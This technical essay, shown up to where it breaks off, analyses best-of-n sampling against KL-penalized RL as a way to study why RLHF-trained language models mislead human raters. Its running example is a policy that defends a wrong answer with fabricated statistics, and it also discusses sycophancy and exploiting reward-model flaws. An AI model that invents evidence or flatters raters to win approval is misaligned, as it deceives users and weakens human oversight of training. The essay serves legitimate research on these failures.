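# Best-of-n sampling as a matched comparison for RL-trained policies

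## The question and the two ways of optimizing against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in building chat models.

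Raters make mistakes, and some wrong answers look right. A language model trained on approval can therefore become better at winning approval without becoming better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where paid human raters approved wrong answers more often after the training than before it. Best-of-n sampling can help explain this rise. It draws n answers from the language model as it was before the training and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without updating the language model. If best-of-n misleads raters as much as the trained model does when both are optimized equally strongly for high scores, then that optimization explains the effect. If the trained model misleads them more, the training contributed something beyond that optimization.

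### How the training works

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue internet text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers until it responds to questions reliably. The result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever picks the next action, which here is the next piece of a word. Developers then collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, which turns the starting policy into the RL policy.

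The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the usual recipe. They took a copy of the fine-tuned model, added a new final layer that outputs a single score r, and trained it on tens of thousands of human choices between two summaries of the same post. For each choice the training minimizes

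−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about people. An answer that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time, and an answer that leads by nothing should win half the time. Only the gaps carry meaning, so developers can set the zero point wherever they like.

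The reinforcement learning step normally uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. It keeps each update small and repeats the cycle with new answers from the updated policy.

Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score. The quantity their algorithm maximized for a question x and an answer y was

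R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

The fraction is the answer's probability under the RL policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. An answer that has become twenty times more probable loses about 3β points, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Averaged over the RL policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues included this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

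### Scores, truth and raters

The running example comes from the study by Wen and colleagues, in which raters read a long passage and judged a model's answer to a question about it. The question was about open-access journals, which are free to read, and asked what a redirection of funds would do. Option A was that it could improve the publications overall. Option B, which is wrong, was that it would increase publishers' funds. The starting policy chose B and supported it with loose remarks about subscriptions and publication fees. The RL policy also chose B, but supported it with what looked like quotations from research, with figures for the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies each year. Wen and colleagues class this statistical evidence as fabricated, and none of the figures concerns publishers' income. The rater still agreed with the answer and gave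 the statistics as the reason.

An answer's proxy reward is the score the reward model gives it. If the statistical defence of B scores one point above a plain, correct defence of A, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the wrong answer about 73% of the time.

The gold reward is the score from whatever judge an experimenter treats as the truth. For the journal question, that judge is the answer key, which gives A a 1 and B a 0. Many questions have no key, and human labels are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the same design with openly available models. It also included a version in which a quarter of the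 training labels were deliberately wrong, because human annotators disagree with each other about that often.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. For example, a policy is overoptimized if its average score rises from 2 to 3 while its share of correct answers drops from 60% to 50%. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human labellers as the judge. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. The lightly optimized policies wrote better summaries than the starting policy. With more optimization, labellers' preferences diverged from what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

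Rater-fooling is a different failure because the human judge is wrong too, as when the rater accepted the invented statistics. The false positive rate measures this as the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct. If a policy gives 100 wrong answers and raters approve 41, the rate is 41%. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both the starting policy and the RL policy got wrong, so that a policy could not change its rate by failing on easier or harder questions.

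There are two gaps to consider, one between the reward model and the raters and one between the raters and the truth. Experiments with a gold reward model measure the gap between the proxy and a stand-in for the raters, so they can't detect when the raters are wrong. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this limit in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The article covers settings where the true objective is available and leaves aside the problem that human preferences may miss it.

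### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing raters' false positive rates on answers from the starting policy and the RL policy can show that the rate changed, but not why, because RLHF does two things at once. It applies optimization pressure, which pushes answers toward high proxy reward. It also updates the weights over many rounds, which may leave the model able to write things it would almost never have written before.

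Changing the reward does not separate the two either. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy with true correctness as the reward, and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong, which is good evidence that a flawed reward matters. But both runs updated the weights, so comparing them does not show whether the flawed reward would have had the same effect without updates.

The experiment needs an arm that optimizes against the reward model without updating the weights, and best-of-n provides one. With n = 16, the journal question might produce nine answers defending A and seven defending B. Of those seven, five ramble, one contradicts itself halfway through, and one confidently cites a study that does not exist. If raters have tended to reward figures and citations, and the reward model has learned that tendency, the answer with the invented study may well score highest and be the one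 the user receives. The weights have not changed, so a second user who asked for a single ordinary answer would get the same mixture as before. Lambert points out that best-of-n is a sampling technique and does not modify the model. He still considers it a valid comparison for methods such as PPO, in part because one can measure the KL divergence of its output in the same way.

### Early uses of best-of-n

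Best-of-n sampling entered this literature when Stiennon and colleagues needed a convenient way to test how well automatic measures of summary quality hold up under heavy optimization. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a starting policy, kept the one that scored highest on the measure under test, and asked labellers to judge the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE, which counts overlapping words between a summary and a human reference, stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than selecting by a learned reward model. The researchers called best-of-n an inefficient optimizer, but they valued it because it is simple and depends only on how a measure ranks the answers, not on the size of the scores.

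The same appendix contains what is probably the earliest matched comparison of the two methods. At equal average proxy reward, labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers mentioned this in passing and did not include the data. The comparison also measured how good the summaries seemed to labellers, not how often labellers approved bad ones.

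A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-n the main method of a working system. The team trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then optimized it against one reward model using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting policy's 68% of the time, and the RL policy's answers to the starting policy's 58% of the time. Best-of-n improved little when it sampled from the RL policy instead of the starting policy, so the team left reinforcement learning out of the models it evaluated as WebGPT.

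The figures of 68 and 58 do not settle which method is better. Each of the 64 attempts browsed the web separately, so best-of-n had far more material to choose from as well as more optimization pressure. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that their reward model was harder for best-of-n to exploit, because most of its training data came from the starting policy and from best-of-n itself. They did not measure invented claims directly because they had found that labellers struggled to spot the subtle ones.

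### Two explanations for misled raters

One explanation is that optimization pressure is enough. The reward model learned from people and shares some of their weaknesses, so any search for answers it scores highly will turn up answers that exploit those weaknesses, whether or not the search uses reinforcement learning updates. This explanation is quite plausible. Wen and colleagues report that their starting policy already fabricated evidence before any reinforcement learning, so a search could have found such answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded choosing references that labellers would find convincing, whether or not those references gave a fair picture. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, a best-of-n system with no reinforcement learning, which tended to accept whatever a question presupposed. The WebGPT evidence is weak, though, because they also thought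 the system had inherited biases from GPT-3, and this tendency could be one of them.

What Lambert calls the elicitation interpretation of training suggests the same conclusion. It holds that the stages after pretraining mostly draw out and amplify abilities the base model already has. If that is true of useful behaviour, there is no obvious reason it should be false of misleading behaviour. Lambert now restricts the view to lighter training recipes and doubts that it fits the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models.

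The rival explanation is that the updates build misleading behaviour which the starting policy hardly shows. How convincing the fabrications are matters more here than whether they occur. According to Wen and colleagues, the starting policy's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, so raters caught them. The RL policy's arguments were coherent. It could have acquired this skill over thousands of updates, each starting from the policy the previous one produced. Nakano and colleagues described how such behaviour might start. A model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and if it ever stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably make it more common. Best-of-n could also return such an answer if one appeared among its samples, but the next draw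 would be no more likely to contain one.

The two explanations lead to different recommendations. If optimization pressure alone is enough to make answers misleading, serving best-of-n answers instead of an RL policy's offers no protection at the same reward-model score, and the effort should go into better raters and reward models. This matters because, as Lambert notes, the premium tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n. If the RL updates add to the effect, a developer who tests a reward model only by selection, which requires no training run, will underestimate how badly an RL policy trained on it could mislead people.

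Much of the disagreement depends on how often the starting policy already writes the persuasive wrong answer. Suppose that one in a hundred of its answers to the journal question contains a convincing invented statistic. A draw of 64 then includes at least one such answer about 47% of the time, and best-of-64 returns it if the reward model ranks it first. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 0.6%, and best-of-64 will look nearly harmless on that question whatever the reward model's weaknesses. An RL policy that regularly misled raters on that question would have to have learned to do so through its updates.

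## What best-of-n does to the starting policy

Whether best-of-n can reproduce an RL policy's misleading answers depends on how much it can change the probability of each answer. One can calculate this change exactly because every request starts with n independent draws from the starting policy.

### How selection reweights the answers

An answer's reward quantile, u, is the probability that a new answer from the starting policy to the same question scores no higher than it does. If the argument with invented statistics about open-access journals scores higher than 99% of the starting policy's answers to that question, its quantile is 0.99.

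Assume for now that no two answers get the same score, and that any particular answer is too rare to turn up twice in one batch. Best-of-n returns an answer y when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces y, each with probability π_start(y|x), and the others all score lower with probability u(y)^(n−1). Multiplying these gives

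π_n(y|x) = n · u(y)^(n−1) · π_start(y|x),

where π_n is the distribution of the answers that best-of-n returns. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on n and on the answer's quantile.

With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely as under the starting policy, and an answer at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely. A median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Answers above roughly the 83rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely. With n = 64, only the top 6.4% of answers become more likely.

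The formula depends only on how the answers rank, not on their scores, which is part of why Stiennon and colleagues valued best-of-n. Doubling or cubing every score would not change which answer wins. If the answer with invented statistics has the top score in its batch, it wins whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by ten points. An RL policy trained on the same scores would respond to that difference, because its training weighs the size of the reward against the KL penalty. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softened version of best-of-n that would also respond to it. This version picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, instead of always taking the top one.

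The win rate follows from a short argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). If we draw n + 1 answers from the starting policy, best-of-n can pick from the first n, and the last is the ordinary answer it is compared with. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, and best-of-n loses only when the last one does, so the win rate is n/(n + 1), or 98.5% for n = 64.

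Any reward model, even one that ranked answers alphabetically, would give best-of-64 a 98.5% win rate over the starting policy by its own scores. In WebGPT, however, human raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting policy's answers only 68% of the time. Some of that gap is noise in human judgement and some is disagreement between the reward model and the raters, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each contributes.

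### The KL divergence and its table

The KL divergence of best-of-n is the average, over the answers it returns, of the logarithm of the factor above. That logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The first term is a constant. For the second, one needs the average of log u when u is the quantile of the returned answer. The quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the returned answer has the largest of n such quantiles, with density n·u^(n−1). The average of log u is then

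∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log u du = −1/n,

and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

OpenAI describes best-of-n as roughly equivalent to keeping the top 1/n of the starting policy's answers. Keeping exactly that slice would give a KL divergence of log n nats from the starting policy, because restricting a distribution to a subset gives a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. The KL divergence for best-of-n is almost one nat lower because it sometimes returns answers from outside the top 1/n. With n = 64, more than a third of the answers it returns come from below the top 1/64.

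Beyond small n, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. The last row of the table shows how far OpenAI could typically go with reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarization, before the true objective began to fall. Taking 60,000 draws per question is impractical when serving users, so in practice best-of-n covers only the lower part of this range.

The KL divergence, like the win rate, does not depend on the reward model. Comparing two reward models at n = 64 therefore matches them at 3.17 nats, as long as the formula's assumptions hold.

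They do not hold exactly. The formula treats answers as points on a continuous scale, and OpenAI states it for distributions without point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. A language model writes sequences of discrete tokens, and every sequence has some probability of its own. Beirami and colleagues give the exact distribution for this case, still without ties between different answers:

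π_n(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Here F(y) is the probability that a draw scores at or below y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly below y. All n draws score at or below y with probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases where all n score strictly below y leaves the cases where y is the best.

For discrete answers, Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence. A discrete answer occupies an interval of quantiles instead of a single point, and best-of-n multiplies the probability of the whole interval by one factor. Averaging the factor over an interval cannot increase the KL divergence. Aminian and colleagues therefore state the formula as an inequality, and they credit a 2024 proof by Youssef Mroueh with removing the assumption that different answers have different scores.

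The size of the formula's error depends on the length of the answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Any particular paragraph-long argument normally has a probability below one in a million, which keeps the error below 0.01 nats for n = 64. The formula can be less accurate for short answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on questions including "What is the capital of France?", where the model has few plausible replies, and found that the formula was already loose at an n of about 20.

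They also propose an estimate that uses the starting probability of the answer best-of-n returned. For n = 64, it gives 3.17 nats if that probability is 1%, the same as the formula to two decimals, and 2.29 nats if it is 10%. They conjecture, without proof, that the average of this estimate never falls below the true KL divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate can vary a lot from one draw to the next when the best answer is so rare that it appears in only some batches.

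An experimenter who applies the plain formula to short answers will therefore overestimate how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy, and will match it with an RL policy that has moved further. If raters are misled more often as policies move, this error would make the RL policy look worse than it should.

### What selection cannot make common

For rater-fooling, how much more likely a particular misleading argument becomes matters more than an average over all answers. Since u is at most 1, the factor n·u^(n−1) is at most n, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. This bound holds for discrete answers and for any reward model, because best-of-n can only return an answer that appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's starting probability.

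The same reasoning covers a whole kind of answer, such as every answer to the journal question that cites an invented study. If a single draw is of this kind with probability p, then n draws contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n therefore returns an answer of this kind with probability at most

1 − (1 − p)^n,

and it reaches that limit only if the reward model ranks every such answer above all the others.

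If the starting policy produces a misleading argument 0.1% of the time, best-of-64 returns it at most 6.2% of the time. The actual rate would usually be lower. If answers with the argument are spread evenly over the top tenth of the scores, best-of-64 returns one about 1% of the time, and if they all score near the 95th percentile, about 0.25% of the time. Even with a reward model that always ranks the argument first, best-of-n needs 693 draws to return it half the time and about 2,300 to return it 90% of the time.

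Suppose the starting policy gets a set of questions wrong every time, and raters approve 40% of its ordinary wrong answers but 90% of those that contain the argument. Its false positive rate is then 40.05%. Best-of-64 can raise the share of answers containing the argument to 6.2% at most, which brings the false positive rate to 43.1% if the other answers are as convincing as before. An RL policy that learned to use the argument every time would have a rate of 90%.

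The limit does not stop best-of-n from selecting misleading answers that are already common. In this example, raters approve two in five of the starting policy's wrong answers. A batch of 16 wrong answers has a 99.97% chance of containing at least one that raters would approve, so a reward model that reliably preferred such answers could push the false positive rate of best-of-16 close to 100%. Any large rise in the false positive rate under best-of-n would have to come from misleading answers that the starting policy already writes often enough for a modest batch to contain one.

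The probability p also differs from question to question. Suppose the argument occurs in 10% of answers to one question in a hundred and never in answers to the rest. Its average rate is again 0.1%, but best-of-64 can return it for at most 1% of questions. The 6.2% limit calculated from the average rate is still valid but loose, so an experimenter who wants a tight limit has to estimate p for each question.

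### Pass/fail rewards

The reward is sometimes a check that an answer either passes or fails, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for true correctness. Most of the answers then tie. Best-of-n returns a passing answer if the batch contains one. If several pass, their rewards are equal, and we assume best-of-n picks among them at random.

If the starting policy passes with probability s, best-of-n passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. The passing answers have the same relative proportions as in the starting policy. As n grows, the output approaches the starting policy conditioned on passing, which is the distribution one would get by sampling until an answer passes. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of that distribution from the starting policy is −log s, so the KL divergence of best-of-n with a pass/fail reward cannot exceed −log s for any n.

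For a starting policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, keeps growing and gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. The win rate against the starting policy, with ties counted as half a win, stops at 75%. The KL ceiling for a pass rate p is log(1/p), which is 1.39 nats at 25% and 4.6 at 1%. On a question where the starting policy never passes, every answer scores zero, so best-of-n returns an ordinary sample from that policy.

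Pass/fail rewards also tighten the limit on how much more likely best-of-n can make a misleading answer. At a pass rate of 25%, no passing answer can become more than four times as likely, whether n is 16 or 1,000. Best-of-n removes failing answers but doesn't favour one passing answer over another, so if the check has a loophole, a wrong answer that exploits it becomes more likely by the same factor as a correct answer.

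### Nearly the best win rate for a given KL divergence

Best-of-n reaches its win rate with almost the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, proved this by finding the policy with the highest win rate at a fixed KL divergence and comparing best-of-n with it.

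The argument rests on the fact that a policy's win rate equals the average quantile of its answers. For example, an answer at the 90th percentile beats a random answer 90% of the time. The best policy therefore maximizes the average quantile minus a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the objective of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the quantile in place of the score. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the answer's quantile and the constant c depends on how much KL divergence the problem allows.

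Best-of-n instead uses the factor n·u^(n−1), which is nearly proportional to the optimal policy's factor when the quantile u is close to 1. There, log u is close to u − 1, so u^(n−1) is close to e^((n−1)(u−1)). As n grows, almost all the returned answers have quantiles close to 1. At n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time, while the optimal policy with the same KL divergence wins about 67.6%. At n = 4, the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 64 they differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Gui and colleagues report that the gap is largest at n = 2 and stays below one percentage point.

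An alternative to best-of-n is to keep sampling until an answer's score reaches a fixed threshold. Beirami and colleagues derive this method's win rate as 1 − w/2 and its KL divergence as log(1/w), where w is the chance that a draw reaches the threshold. To match the 98.5% win rate of best-of-64, it needs only about 33 draws on average, but it moves the output further from the starting policy, with a KL divergence of 3.48 nats instead of 3.17.

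Gui and colleagues assume that answers form a continuum and that different answers have different scores. They show that the resulting error approaches zero as the probability of each individual answer does, so these assumptions introduce little error for long answers. The more important assumption here is that the reward used to select answers also determines which answer wins. If the reward model has learned to give invented statistics high scores, best-of-n is a nearly optimal way to win under that reward model, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the winning answers are true or whether people would approve of them.

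The win rate also counts narrow and wide wins equally. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that it is the wrong goal when scores have a meaningful absolute scale. A policy that maximizes the average score can achieve a higher average than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, because it can favour answers that win by a wide margin.

Two policies can also have similar win rates and KL divergences and still write different answers. In a model with only three possible answers, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the optimal policy had almost the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but could distribute probability over the answers quite differently. Gui and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and a closely related method. At win rates comparable to those of a model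 they had trained to imitate best-of-8, both methods nearly doubled the average length of the answers, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect that change well. The models had only 2.8 billion parameters, and neither method is the reinforcement learning that Wen and colleagues used, but answer length might well sway a rater.

### Scores for every n from one batch

A researcher could measure how the gold reward changes with n by running best-of-n many times for each value of n and averaging the results. This wastes most of the answers, because each run of best-of-64 uses 64 draws to produce a single measurement, and those draws contribute nothing to the estimate for n = 16. Nakano and colleagues give a better estimator in an appendix to the WebGPT paper.

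The method draws N answers to a question, where N is at least as large as the largest n of interest, and sorts them by proxy reward from worst to best. It then considers every possible subset of n answers, takes the top answer of each subset, and averages the gold rewards of those top answers. Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom is the best of a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

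C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is unbiased, because each subset is itself a fair batch of n independent draws.

Suppose the starting policy gives five answers to the journal question, where A is correct. The table lists them in order of proxy reward and gives each answer's weight for n from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Gold reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
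|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, rambling | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, contradicts itself | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, plain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, well argued | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, with invented statistics | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Estimated share correct | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The share of correct answers rises from 40% to 50% as selection removes the poor defences of B, then falls to zero as larger batches more often include the answer with invented statistics, which is then selected. Five answers to one question are far too few to draw conclusions from, and a real experiment would average over many questions. Even then, estimates for n close to N are noisy, because they depend almost entirely on the one or two top-ranked answers to each question.

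If raters judge the same five answers, the weights also give a false positive rate, which is the weight on approved wrong answers divided by the weight on all wrong answers. Suppose raters approve only one of the three wrong answers, the one with the statistics. The rate is then 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%, at n = 1 and 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, at n = 2. With many questions, one should average each of the two weights across questions before dividing, since a question with hardly any wrong answers would otherwise distort the result.

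Nakano and colleagues ranked the answers with the reward model they were optimizing against. They did not have human judgements for every answer, so they scored the answers with a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data. The resulting predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to become too optimistic at larger n, because heavy selection would eventually exploit the second reward model as well. Both models learned from the same kind of human comparisons, so a mistake that most raters make would probably appear in both.

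The KL formula depends only on n, so it requires no sampling. OpenAI combined it with this estimator to plot gold reward against the amount of optimization, using a single set of answers per question.

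## How RL can move a policy further than selection can

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. RL has no such cap, but in its ideal form, KL-penalized RL is like best-of-n in that it only reweights answers the starting policy could already give.

### The exponential tilt

Suppose a developer could choose the distribution of answers to each question freely, without having to store it in a network's weights. The distribution that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence is

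π_tilt(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's answers to that question. This distribution is the exponential tilt of the starting policy. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective. For any policy π, this gives

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_start) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_tilt).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only if π is the tilt, so no other policy does as well.

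The penalty coefficient β sets how strongly the tilt favours high scores. When one answer scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 20 at β = 1/3. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero for every β.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the tilt to work out which behaviours RL will amplify. The paper focuses mainly on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but its first three theorems apply to any behaviour that can be measured in an answer. For the journal question, let g be 1 if an answer cites an invented study and 0 otherwise. The average of g is then the share of answers that cite one.

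Theorem 1 gives the change in that share under the tilt:

share under the tilt − share under the starting policy = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance runs over the starting policy's answers. It is positive if answers that cite an invented study have, on average, a larger weight e^(r/β) than answers that do not. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show, the right-hand side becomes

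p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / Z,

where p is the starting share, W₁ is the average weight of the answers that show the behaviour, and W₀ is the average weight of the rest.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimization, where β is large. The weight e^(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and the share of answers that show the behaviour changes by approximately Cov(g, r)/β. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it score higher on average than the others.

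Theorem 3 is the counterpart for best-of-n:

share under best-of-n − share under the starting policy = n · Cov(g, u^(n−1)),

where u is the answer's reward quantile. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to rank near the top. As n grows, u^(n−1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-ranked answers, so only those affect the result. Theorem 3 describes best-of-n exactly, provided that ties have probability zero, while Theorems 1 and 2 describe the ideal optimum that a training run only approximates.

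Both methods therefore amplify a behaviour that is over-represented among the starting policy's high-reward answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies biases but does not create them, and that the biases must come from the learned reward. Their experiments with sycophancy are consistent with this.

Stronger optimization can reverse whether a behavior becomes more or less common. In an example adapted from the same paper, every answer that cites an invented study scores 1, while 99% of the other answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. The invented studies have the higher average score, 1 against 0.03, so weak optimization makes them more common. Once β falls below about 0.45, the few answers that score 3 gain enough probability to make invented studies rarer than they were at the start. Under best-of-n, if half of the starting policy's answers cite an invented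 study, the share rises at first and drops back below half at n = 139. An experimenter who tests a reward model only with small n could therefore predict the wrong direction for a heavily optimized policy.

### The size of the lead and the rank

Shapira and colleagues also infer from the factor p(1 − p) that amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. This holds under weak optimization, but a large enough reward advantage can still amplify a rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of answers to the journal question cite an invented study, and these answers score two points higher than all the others. The tilt raises their share to 6.9% at β = 1 and to 80% at β = 1/3.

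If the other 99% of answers also differ from one another by no more than a hundredth of a point, the tilt at β = 1/3 has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats, almost the same as best-of-64, which returns an invented study only 47% of the time. The rates differ because best-of-64 also moves probability from ordinary answers that score slightly lower to those that score slightly higher, which uses up KL divergence for almost no gain in reward. The tilt leaves the ordinary answers in nearly their original proportions and moves probability to the invented studies instead.

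Selection can also move a policy further than RL does. If answers that cite invented studies score 0.01 points higher than the others, the tilt at β = 1/3 raises their share from 1% to about 1.03%. Best-of-64 returns one of these answers 47% of the time, because it picks the highest-scoring answer, however small the lead.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a small example of the same effect, with three possible answers whose starting probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, returns the highest-scoring answer 19% of the time and achieves an average score of 0.24. A tilt with the same KL divergence returns that answer 34% of the time and achieves an average score of 0.32. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the tilt only when n is around 50. The paper proposes a softened best-of-n,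 like the one that Aminian and colleagues analyse, whose output approaches the tilt as n grows. The softened version also has difficulty with rare answers.

### Where real training departs from the tilt

So far we have treated RL as an ideal optimizer that handles every question separately, but a real policy is a network with one set of weights for all questions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that exact KL-penalized RL finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the tilt among those the network can represent.

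Because a policy uses the same weights for every question, training it on one question can change its answers to others. If invented statistics earn high scores on the journal question, the updates that make them more likely there will probably also make them more likely on questions about medicine or law, and they could appear on questions where the reward model never scored such an answer. Best-of-n doesn't have this effect because it selects among samples for each question separately and leaves the weights unchanged.

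RL also samples from the policy that it is changing, which lets small shifts compound. For example, a developer could draw two answers, keep the better one, and train the model to imitate the result. If the imitation is perfect, one answer from the new model is as good as the better of two from the starting policy. Repeating the procedure with the new model gives the best of four. After 20 rounds, a single answer is equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, with a KL divergence of 12.9 nats from the starting policy, although no step compared more than two answers. The extra computation happens during training, and the trained model then needs only one draw per question.

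Sampling from the current policy can also change the output in ways that the reward does not require. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in training that rewards correct answers. Correct solutions that are already likely are sampled more often, so the updates reinforce them more often and make them even more likely. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for 20 passes over a set of problems. After the fifth pass, accuracy on separate problems levelled off at around 72%, while the success rate on the training problems kept rising from 69% to 77%. They argue that the later updates mostly narrowed the range of correct solutions. Since all correct solutions earned the same reward, a tilt would have preserved their relative proportions.

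Changes like this can add a lot to the KL divergence. If the starting policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase and the RL policy opens every answer with it, this change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats. That exceeds the entire KL divergence of best-of-64, even if the phrase has no effect on the reward. Such changes would also help explain why Stiennon and colleagues saw a larger KL divergence for PPO than for best-of-n at equal proxy reward.

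The KL divergence of a tilt also varies between questions, depending on how widely the scores vary, whereas best-of-n with long answers has the same KL divergence on every question. If a question's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt's KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). At β = 1, this is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 and 4.5 nats for σ = 3. The average over two such questions is 2.5 nats, which matches best-of-32. But the tilt moves the policy only about as far as best-of-3 on the first question and about as far as best-of-244 on the second. If raters are misled mostly on the second kind of question, the average understates how strongly RL has optimized there.

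### A trick that starts at one in a million

Suppose the starting policy uses a particular persuasive trick in one answer out of a million, and RL raises this to half of all answers. The smallest KL divergence that can raise a share from p to one half is

½ · log(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

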